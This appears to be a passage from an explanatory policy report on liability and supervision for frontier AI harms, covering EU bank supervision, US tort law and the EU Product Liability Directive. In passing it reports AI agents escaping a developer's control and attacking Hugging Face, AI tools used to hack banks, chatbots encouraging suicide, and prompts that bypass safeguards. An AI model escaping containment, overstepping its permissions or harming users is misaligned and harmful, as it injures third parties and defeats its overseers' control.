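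Overseers would inspect the security, backup arrangements and incident handling of a developer designated under DORA, to protect its financial customers. They could reasonably ask whether the developer's AI agents might escape into a bank's systems, but DORA would give them little basis for examining whether a model could help someone develop biological weapons, or for holding back a model that no bank uses.

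### The ECB's demand for AI-cybersecurity plans

On 7 July 2026, the day the European Commission published its plan for AI and cybersecurity, the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote to the more than 100 large banks it supervises directly. It instructed them to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with AI-related cyber threats, as reported in eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning* (2026).

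Each plan had to cover governance, resources, completion dates, the handling of software vulnerabilities and the bank's exposure to outside suppliers. The ECB told boards to assess whether their staffing, budgets and controls could support faster patching and AI-assisted defence. This gives supervisors dates and budgets they can use to check how a bank is responding to AI risks, which the OCC's framework does not do.

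The letter carries no penalty of its own, but the ECB can follow up with a binding decision and penalise a bank that ignores it. These supervisory documents are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how good the plans are. Some banks may also struggle to follow the instruction to use AI in defence, because developers have restricted their strongest cyber models to selected organisations.

The ECB kept pressing banks while they were writing their plans. By mid-October it and the Bank of England were pushing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes's *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (2026). Supervisors feared that AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than they had expected, and an executive at a large European bank worried about major damage within six months.

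### AI-enabled attacks on the financial system

An attack that stopped a country's payments for a week would be a catastrophe in the sense used here, even if nobody lost their savings, because employers couldn't pay wages and shops couldn't restock. Attackers may already be using AI against banks. Anand and colleagues report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, a person in China probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks.

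Bank supervision is better prepared for such an attack than most of the law on private companies. Supervisors know which institutions matter most, inspect them continuously and can make them spend money before anything goes wrong. The emphasis on recovery is also sensible, because AISI's tests suggest that a determined attacker with the best models may get through good defences, and a bank that can rebuild its account records from a protected copy can survive the break-in.

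Supervision is weaker for risks that span many banks. SR 26-2 advises a bank to consider how its own models depend on one another and on common data, but no bank can see how many of its competitors rely on the same model. If thousands of lenders used one frontier model with a hidden flaw, they could all make the same mistake, or fall for the same trick, at once. DORA's registers let EU authorities look for this kind of dependence, but US regulators have no comparable register. A federal council can place a non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision if its failure could threaten the financial system, but only if its business is mainly financial, which rules out AI developers.

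Loss of control could begin inside a bank if an agent with permission to move money did something nobody intended. Anand and colleagues report that US agencies are asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The OCC's examiners may look at how a bank would detect, contain and suspend a failing agent, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). These are good questions about any powerful agent, but examiners can put them only to banks and, within limits, to banks' suppliers.

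If OpenAI's escaped agents had attacked a US bank instead of Hugging Face in July, the bank would have had 36 hours to tell its regulator, and examiners could have made the bank fix its defences. But banking law would not have required OpenAI to report the escape to any regulator or to contain its agents before the next test.

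## Negligence and product liability in the United States

A bank that lost money to escaped agents could at least sue the developer under tort law, the branch of civil law that makes people pay for injuries they wrongfully cause. Tort law applies to anyone, including companies that train frontier models, regardless of their sector, their size or the intended use of their product. Judges have made most of it case by case, and each of the 50 states has its own version.

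In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) expects tort law to govern many of the risks of frontier AI in the United States until legislators provide something more comprehensive. But a court normally acts only after someone has been hurt, and usually orders only a payment.

### What a plaintiff must prove

A victim can sue a developer for negligence, for selling a defective product, or for carrying on an abnormally dangerous activity, and can argue all three in one lawsuit.

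To win in negligence, the plaintiff must prove that the developer owed them a duty of reasonable care, that it fell short of that care, that the failure caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. A grid operator that has never bought anything from the developer can therefore sue it.

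Courts decide what care was reasonable by looking at expert opinion, industry practice and any safety statute the company broke. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula under which a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. If a $1 million test would remove a 1 in 100 chance of $500 million in damage, it prevents an average of $5 million in damage, so a company that skipped it was negligent under the formula. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but the formula fairly summarizes the comparison they make.

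Causation is often harder to prove than carelessness. The grid operator would have to show that the attacker used this developer's model and would probably have failed without it. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a victim of bank password theft may never find out that AI was involved.

Courts also tend to excuse a defendant when a third party's unforeseeable crime caused the harm. Developers will struggle to argue that crimes committed with their models were unforeseeable, because they publish warnings about exactly these crimes. Still, some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. State courts could easily split over AI in the same way.

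In product liability, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant commercially supplied a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. If a bottle explodes because of a flaw in the glass, the plaintiff doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. But most claims about AI concern the design, and for these, courts in many states ask whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost, which is close to a negligence test. California is more generous to plaintiffs. They can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design caused the injury, unless the maker then proves that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger.

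Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities covers activities such as blasting, storing explosives in a town and keeping wild animals. The plaintiff must prove that the activity qualifies and that the injury resulted from the danger that makes it abnormal. Taking every possible care is no defence. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts consider how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much it benefits society. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, since few companies do it and the risks may be unusually large. But courts seldom add to the list, and they typically stop applying the rule once a dangerous object has left the defendant's control. The rule therefore fits an accident in a developer's own data centre better than the misuse of a model the developer has released.

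### How courts have treated chatbots

Most of the case law so far concerns chatbots and their users' mental health. The first important ruling came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the maker of Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, but Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including wrongful death, and dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

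The company had argued that it provided a service, not a product. Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. This distinction would be hard to draw in a case about weapons, because a chatbot's instructions for growing a pathogen look like ideas or expressions, while the weak safeguards that allowed them look like a design defect.

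Character Technologies also relied on the First Amendment. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. She was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, which decided only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a claim. Conway then refused to let the company appeal early. Ramakrishnan notes that in January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle this case and four related ones. The settlement prevented an appeals court from reviewing Conway's reasoning and a jury from hearing the evidence.

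The largest group of cases is in California. On 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered the coordination of lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT harmed users' mental health and pushed some of them to suicide. He put the cases on hold until a trial judge could take them over. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, and MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12.

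*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a teenager who died by suicide. The plaintiffs argue under California's consumer expectations test that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service". Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that, by June 2026, the court had not decided whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death. It also reports that courts in general had not adopted a broad theory of duty or defect for generative AI.

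A plaintiff who challenges a product's design usually has to identify a better one. The National Law Review article quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative model chooses certain words over others. If nobody can trace a sentence to a design choice, it is hard to say which choice was wrong. Plaintiffs avoid this problem by arguing that the company could have added safeguards around the model to protect users and flag worrying conversations. A jury can assess these safeguards without knowing how the model works inside.

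AI companies may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute that protects online services from claims over content that other people wrote. This defense has helped social media companies but looks weaker for a chatbot, which composes its own replies.

The lawsuit that most resembles catastrophic misuse concerns a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The same arguments about foreseeability and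 speech would come up if someone used an AI model to build a weapon or attack a power grid.

Google faces similar claims. In May 2026, in a suit brought by a father over his son's suicide, it argued that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence*. In November, lawyers for a 13-year-old girl sued Google over conversations with its Gemini chatbot on a school computer, with claims including defective design, failure to warn and negligence, according to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026). In July, a judge refused to dismiss a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements made by Google's AI (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)).

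Negligence may prove the easier claim to win. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. At the time, courts still disagreed about whether a social media platform is a product. The companies' design choices and the injuries in that case resemble those in the chatbot suits.

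State governments have found a way to sue without proving an individual injury. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits accusing OpenAI mainly of making unfounded claims about safety, and Florida had sued in June over similar concerns (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Iowa's suit has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. If the suits over safety claims succeed, they will penalize developers that promise too much but put less pressure on those that make no promises.

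### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Many scholars want courts to treat AI models as products or dangerous activities. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that ordinary negligence should be the main basis of liability because the same general-purpose model can be a chatbot, a programmer or an agent that carries out its own plans. Each specialised branch of tort law is designed for something narrower, whereas negligence applies broadly to conduct that foreseeably endangers others.

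He also lists ways a model can do harm without a commercial sale. A developer may run a model only inside the company, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A thief may steal weights that the developer stored carelessly. The developer may publish the weights for free. It may also give a few organisations private access to a model or a customised version of it, which may not count as commercial distribution. Product liability could miss all of these cases, even in a state that classifies AI models as products. A plaintiff suing in negligence can instead argue that a reasonable company would not have run the model that way, or would have guarded the weights better.

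Negligence also covers carelessly giving someone a product that has no defect. For example, a car owner who lends a car to a drunk friend can be liable if the friend crashes. A developer might likewise be liable for giving a powerful hacking model to a customer it had good reason to distrust.

Ramakrishnan adds that product liability may distort a jury's thinking by directing attention to the finished product and the consumer. A model that writes attack code for a criminal on request meets its consumer's expectations but endangers other people. The most important failures may also lie in the developer's procedures, such as rushed tests or poor monitoring. He thinks extending product liability to AI may be justified on balance, but finds the case weaker than many of his colleagues do.

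He objects to strict liability because a developer isn't paid for all the good its model does. If a model finds flaws in widely used software, for example, millions of people who never pay the developer become safer. If the developer had to pay for every harm, including crimes by its users, but collected only part of the benefit, it might withhold a tool that does more good than harm. Under negligence, a court can count those benefits when it decides what was reasonable.

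Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence law has gaps. It usually covers physical injury and property damage, but purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a badly tested AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the agent can't be sued and the developer may not be liable. Ramakrishnan wants judges to extend the developer's duty to cases where the model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

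Proving carelessness can also be expensive, because the developer holds the evidence. He therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide, the jury could infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. A stronger version would make the developer prove it had been careful.

The last problem Ramakrishnan identifies is that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating the risks of their own models, and no change to the liability rules would fix it. Suppose a safety team tests whether a model can help a novice grow a virus, and the result is alarming. If someone later misuses the model, the victims' lawyers can obtain the report and use it to show that the company knew of the danger, whereas a company that never ran the test has no such report. Society relies on developers to discover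 these dangers, which is one reason he also wants regulation that applies before any harm occurs.

Failing to look for a danger can also be negligent. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a departure from industry safety practice as strong evidence of carelessness, so a developer that skipped a test its rivals all run would be vulnerable to a negligence claim. But a researcher who wants to look for a danger that no other company has considered cannot cite industry practice to justify the test, and the company's lawyers may well prefer not to know the result.

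### The case for strict liability and punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027. He doubts negligence law is adequate because nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable model reliably safe. If a developer used the best available methods and the model still caused a disaster, a jury might find that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the victims would get nothing. The careful decision might have been not to build the model, but courts rarely examine that choice in a negligence case. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay even if it had taken reasonable care, so it would have to weigh the remaining danger itself before going ahead.

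The older argument for strict product liability is that an injured person is badly placed to find evidence of what went wrong in a factory. Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University, has developed this argument at length. It applies well to frontier AI because finding out what went wrong in a training run is even harder for an injured person. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine is meant to ease the same evidence problem without strict liability.

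Strict liability also reduces the legal disadvantage of knowing about a danger, because the developer is liable whether or not it knew. The developer still has an incentive to keep quiet about evidence that links a model to an injury.

Weil's most distinctive proposal is that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that the developer had risked a disaster too large to compensate. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that condition in these cases.

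Suppose a developer's project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, an expected loss of $100 million. The project also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident of the same type that costs $10 million. To make the developer bear the full expected cost of the catastrophe, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages after the small accident, since 1 in 10 times $1 billion is $100 million.

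Weil's proposal faces a constitutional obstacle because the award would be 100 times the victim's loss. The US Supreme Court wrote in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be lawful. An award of nine times $10 million, or $90 million, would supply only 9% of the missing incentive. Many states also cap punitive damages by statute. A lawyer could argue that the ratio should reflect the harm that nearly happened, which the Supreme Court has sometimes been willing to consider, but a developer would certainly contest an award of this size.

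The proposal also depends on a small accident happening first. The July attack on Hugging Face looks like the sort of warning Weil has in mind, but a novice may succeed in releasing an engineered virus without any such warning.

### When the damage exceeds what the company can pay

A defendant is judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages a court could award. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that victims are then not fully compensated and that the company has too little reason to prevent the harm.

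A short calculation shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose a company has assets A and a yearly probability p of causing harm H. The expected yearly harm is p × H, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected yearly liability is p × min(H, A), where min means the smaller of the two amounts.

The table compares what a safety measure is worth to society with what it saves a hypothetical company in liability. The company has $50 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster, which the measure would halve. It is assumed to be strictly liable, so it always pays if it can. The figures for Hurricane Katrina and the cost of Covid-19 to the United States are those Friedman uses.

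| Harm if the disaster happens (H) | Expected harm per year | Expected liability per year | Value to society of halving the risk | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $125 billion (Hurricane Katrina) | $125 million | $50 million | $62.5 million | $25 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $50 million | $500 million | $25 million |
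| $16 trillion (Covid-19) | $16 billion | $50 million | $8 billion | $25 million |

A company with $50 billion in assets has the same financial interest as society in preventing a $10 billion disaster. Once the harm exceeds $50 billion, that interest stops growing, because the company cannot pay more than it has. Halving the risk of a $1 trillion disaster would justify spending up to $500 million a year, but liability gives the company reason to spend only $25 million, or 5% of that. A company with $500 billion in assets would have reason to spend $250 million, still half of the justified amount.

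The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in 1986 and found that negligence reduces it somewhat more than strict liability does. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway, so taking care removes its whole expected liability. In the $1 trillion example, the company would spend up to $50 million a year on the measure under negligence and up to $25 million under strict liability. Both sums are far below the $500 million that would be reasonable under Learned Hand's formula. The advantage of negligence shrinks if a careless company can show that the disaster would have happened even with proper care.

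These figures leave out other reasons to be careful, such as reputation, criminal law, and the staff's wish not to hurt anyone. They also leave out pressures to be less careful. Friedman argues that developers are in a race where spending money and computing power on safety can let a rival get ahead, so each may cut corners even if all would prefer to go more slowly.

Actual liability may be lower than p × min(H, A), because the company pays only if a court makes it pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. Victims may also be unable to prove which model was involved. If a disaster destroyed the courts or killed the people who would have sued, the company would pay nothing, however rich it was, so the prospect of paying compensation gives companies no incentive to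 prevent such disasters.

### Insurance and shared liability

Legislators could require developers to carry liability insurance, as most states require of drivers. With cover of C, the company and its insurer could together pay up to A + C, so the victims of a large accident would get more money. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards and charge a careless company more before anything goes wrong, which a court usually can't do. Weil also favours such a requirement.

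Insurers have to be willing to sell the cover, however, and they need enough data to set a premium. In a 2017 article on self-driving cars, Geistfeld argued that makers could provide this data by testing a fleet extensively before sale. Buyers could then see from the premium how much risk remained. This works because cars crash often, mostly one at a time, and in ways that past crashes help to predict.

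A catastrophe caused by a frontier model has none of these features. There are no past cases from which to estimate p, and a single flaw could cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day. An insurer that guessed wrong could fail along with the developer. In July 2026, Claims Journal reported growing interest in excluding AI from insurance policies. A statutory requirement for $1 trillion of cover would effectively ban frontier development. A $1 billion requirement would help with ordinary accidents but hardly affect the bottom rows of the table.

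If insurers won't cover the largest harms, that is also an argument against strict liability for them. Strict liability is attractive partly because a company can insure against the cost and spread it across its customers through its prices. Without insurance, the company carries the risk itself until it fails.

Friedman proposes that if one AI developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay in full, the others would have to cover the rest, in shares based on how risky each one was. A formula could estimate riskiness from the computing power a company uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. He takes the idea from the state guaranty funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company collapses.

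Suppose five developers each have $50 billion. In the $1 trillion example, the industry's expected liability rises from $50 million a year to $250 million, or a quarter of the expected harm. The developer creating the risk can still lose only its own $50 billion. But its four competitors now have a combined expected liability of $200 million a year, and they understand the technology better than any insurer or regulator. Friedman expects them to share safety tools and agree on outside audits, and suggests an antitrust exemption to remove legal doubt about this cooperation.

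A developer might take more risks if other developers pay for its failures. Friedman's simplest answer to this concern is that the others should pay only after the liable company has run out of money. He also points out that the public already bears the costs a company cannot cover, and can do much less about them than a rival developer can.

Two weaknesses are harder to fix. The five companies' assets would probably not be worth $250 billion after an AI catastrophe, because investors would sell shares in all of them at once. Developers outside the United States and anyone running a downloaded model could stay out of the scheme, although careful American companies would still be paying for their American rivals.

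The United States has combined compulsory insurance with a cap on liability before. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each large nuclear power plant must carry $500 million of private insurance, and all the operators must contribute if an accident at any plant costs more. This provides about $16 billion in total, and the operators are not liable for damages beyond that. Congress accepted the cap because private companies would not have built reactors without it.

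Judges could adopt some of these repairs alone, and others need a statute.

| Repair | Who could adopt it | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine and wider duty of care | State judges | Harm larger than the developer's assets |
| Strict liability for frontier development | State judges, who seldom extend it, or legislators | Harm larger than the developer's assets |
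| Weil's punitive damages without malice | Judges in some states, and legislators where statutes limit such awards, subject to the Constitution | Catastrophes with no smaller accident beforehand |
| Compulsory insurance | Legislators only | Harm above the policy limit |
| Friedman's shared liability | Legislators only | Harm above the industry's combined assets |

Judges would also change the law slowly and unevenly. A court can change the law only when a suitable case reaches it, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment can take years or decades and that most viable claims settle first. *Garcia*, for example, settled less than eight months after the ruling.

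## The EU's new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whereas American courts are still deciding case by case whether a chatbot is one. The directive makes manufacturers liable for harm their defective products cause to people, even if the manufacturers were careful. It applies to products that enter the EU market from 9 December 2026 and replaces a 1985 directive, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software sold on its own was a product.

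In May 2026 the EU corrected the new directive's start date, so that it covers products placed on the market "after 8 December" instead of "after 9 December". The 1985 directive still applies only to products placed on the market before 9 December, so under the original wording neither directive would have covered a product launched on that day.

### Who is liable

The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, or a company that puts its own name on a product someone else made. The directive covers software whether customers download it or use it over the internet, so OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "software-based service" would do little to exempt it.

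Under the directive, a deployer that builds a frontier model into its own product is the product's manufacturer. The model is a component, and its developer is also liable if a defect in the model made the product defective. The victim can claim the full amount from either company, and the two can then argue over who should bear the cost. A developer's contract might cap what it owes a deployer at twelve months of fees, as banks' suppliers do, but that cap would not bind a person injured by the product.

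If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. For a developer in San Francisco, the importer could be a subsidiary in Dublin that sells its subscriptions. Distributors and some online marketplaces become liable if they can't tell the victim who supplied the product.

### Defects and missing updates

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Courts look at the product's design and presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use, the other products it connects to and the people it is meant for. Warnings, however many, don't make an unsafe product safe. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour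 is answerable for that behaviour.

Manufacturers normally escape liability for a defect that arose after the product left their hands. This defence doesn't cover software they still control, which includes any software they can still update. A company is therefore liable if a security flaw it left unpatched leads to an injury, but not if the owner failed to install an available patch. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates. From December 2027, a breach of the design rules in the Cyber Resilience Act will help claimants prove a defect.

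The preamble to the European Union's directive does not treat information as a product, and this exclusion could matter a great deal for chatbots. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product, although its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer would compare it to the newspaper. The injured user would reply that the defect was in the software that composed the advice. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) expects courts will have to work out when software errors justify a claim.

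### Which losses count

Only individuals can claim for their own losses, but their heirs, or an insurer that has already paid them, can take over a claim, and an organisation may sue on behalf of many victims. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. Victims no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

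People cannot claim under the directive for financial loss alone, or for a breach of privacy or discrimination alone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive would not change that, because nobody has suffered an injury or lost property.

The new directive forbids member states from capping a company's liability. The 1985 directive let them set a cap for deaths and injuries caused by the same defect, and Germany's was €85 million. Removing the caps matters for catastrophic risks, although a developer still can't pay more than it has. Member states may set up compensation funds for victims of insolvent companies but don't have to.

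### Help with proof

People injured by an AI product usually can't see how it works, so the directive gives them two kinds of help.

The first is disclosure. A claimant with enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, but the company may have to compile new documents and present them in a form that people can understand. This is a big change in countries where parties to a lawsuit rarely see each other's files. The law firm Reed Smith warns in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that disclosure could extend to advice from in-house lawyers, which many member states don't treat as confidential.

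Claimants would have an obvious reason to seek a developer's reports on its own safety tests. Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage testing therefore applies in the EU too, though less strongly, because liability under the directive is strict.

The second kind of help is a set of presumptions, which the company can try to rebut. A court must presume that a product was defective in any of these cases:

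- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm.

The malfunction rule resembles the doctrine Ramakrishnan wants American judges to adopt. If a claimant establishes a defect and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm.

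If none of these rules applies and a case is too complex to prove in the ordinary way, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. In the preamble's example of AI, a claimant would not have to explain how the system works or how that makes the case hard to prove.

### Free models, unknowable defects and older models

The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, such as a small model that a student publishes as a hobby. It usually does cover software that a company charges for or supplies in return for users' personal data. It is less clear whether it covers a company that publishes a model's weights for free and earns money from a hosted version. Januschewsky, who builds software in Austria, thinks the business context probably matters more than the weights being free. Many licences for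 downloadable models also restrict how people may use them, so they don't match the preamble's description of open source. If a deployer builds a non-commercial model into a product it sells, the deployer, not the model's maker, is liable for the model's flaws.

A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the company knew. If the company still controls the product, later discoveries count too, so a developer that hosts its own model would probably lose this defence soon after researchers published the flaw.

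Frontier developers are likely to try this defence. It might succeed for a dangerous ability that no existing test could reveal. It should fail for weaknesses that the field knows about but can't yet fix, such as prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether anyone could have fixed it. Weil objected that under negligence, a developer using the best available methods would owe nothing, but the directive mostly avoids that result.

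Models already on the EU market before 9 December, including GPT-6.2 Astra as released, stay under the 1985 rules. An update that substantially modifies a model brings it under the new directive, because the law treats the result as a new product from the day of the update. Unless other safety rules set a threshold, a modification is substantial when it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A routine bug fix would not qualify, but retraining that made a model much better at hacking might.

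Under this test, a developer whose first risk assessment predicted the new ability could argue that the update was not substantial and that the older, weaker rules still applied.

It is also unclear whether the new rules apply when a new customer signs up for an old model. EU product law normally counts each item separately, so a kettle that first goes on sale in January 2027 falls under the new rules even if its design is older. Nobody has settled how to apply this to software that millions of people use on the same servers.

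### National laws

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and at least four of the 27 had passed their laws by early December. In August, Reed Smith counted three states that had passed laws (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had drafts, and seven that had taken first steps, including France and Ireland. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany passed its law on 8 October. Austria's justice ministry had published a draft, but as of 4 December the government had not put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky.

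In a country that misses the deadline, a victim can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Judges there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to sue the state for the delay.

The directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own, with a few exceptions. Finland will keep its long-standing refusal to accept the defence that a defect was unknowable. A developer might therefore owe damages in Finland for a flaw it would not be liable for in Germany, which keeps the defence for almost everything except genetic engineering. Reed Smith also notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording for when a case is too hard to prove. The directive doesn't expressly allow that difference, so the courts may have to decide whether it is permitted. Covington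 expects the new rules to lead to more claims.

### Example: a fire at home

Suppose a woman in Munich buys a newly launched home assistant in January 2027. It controls her appliances in response to voice commands and relies on a frontier model running on an American developer's servers. She asks it to warm up the living room, and it turns on the oven, which has a chopping board inside. The fire burns her hand and destroys the kitchen and her laptop.

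She has a strong claim for her medical costs, her lost wages and the damage to her kitchen. She can claim for the laptop even if she sometimes used it for work, and for the cost of recovering her family photos, but not for her work files. She doesn't have to find out why the model turned on the oven. Doing that in response to her request is probably an obvious malfunction, so the court would presume a defect and could then presume that it caused the fire.

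She can sue the assistant's maker, the developer of its language model, or both. The developer would probably argue that the maker should never have let a language model control an oven without asking the user for confirmation. This defence might succeed, because a component maker isn't liable when the defect lies in the design of the finished product. She would still have her claim against the assistant's maker.

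### Example: a blackout in a city

Suppose an attacker uses a frontier model to find a way into the control system of a city's electricity network and to write the attack code. The model went on sale in the EU in 2027. The city, which owns the network, loses power for a week in winter, and several residents die.

| Loss | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Deaths and illness among residents | Yes, if they can prove a defect and its link to the harm |
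| Food spoiled in residents' freezers | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Pay lost by residents who weren't hurt | No, because it is purely financial |
| A hotel company's cancelled bookings | No, because the hotel is a company and the loss is purely financial |
| The city's damaged equipment and emergency shelters | No, because the city is not a human being |

The city's own claim therefore fails before a court considers the model. If the city paid for residents' medical treatment, national law might transfer their claims to the city, but the city would have to prove everything the residents would.

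The residents would have most trouble proving a defect, because the model did what its user asked. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, but the preamble's examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the behaviour of children. The presumption of defect for obvious malfunctions would not help the residents, because the preamble limits foreseeable use to lawful behaviour in that context. A court might apply the same limit whenever it decides whether a product is defective.

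The residents could reply that the test is what the public may expect, and that the public expects a model on general sale not to write working attacks on power grids. Their argument would be stronger if the developer had advertised safeguards that failed against a simple trick. They could not rely only on a rival's better safeguards, since a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

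If the residents proved a defect, the attacker's crime would not reduce what the developer owed them. The directive is clearer on this than American law, which sometimes excuses a company when a third party commits a crime. But the preamble's example is an attacker who exploits a security flaw in the defective product itself. That fits the network's control system better than the model, so the residents might have a stronger claim against the control system's maker, especially if it had left a known flaw unpatched. Much of this equipment is old, however, so the 1985 rules would apply to it.

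The residents would also need to know which model the attacker used. The directive requires defendants to disclose evidence, but national law determines whether anyone else must. Unless the police found the attacker's chat history, the residents might not know which developer to sue.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The city could still sue the developer for negligence under national law, which the Product Liability Directive leaves in place. The European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have made some negligence claims easier for both companies and individuals. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a link between a defendant's fault and what its AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's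 centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

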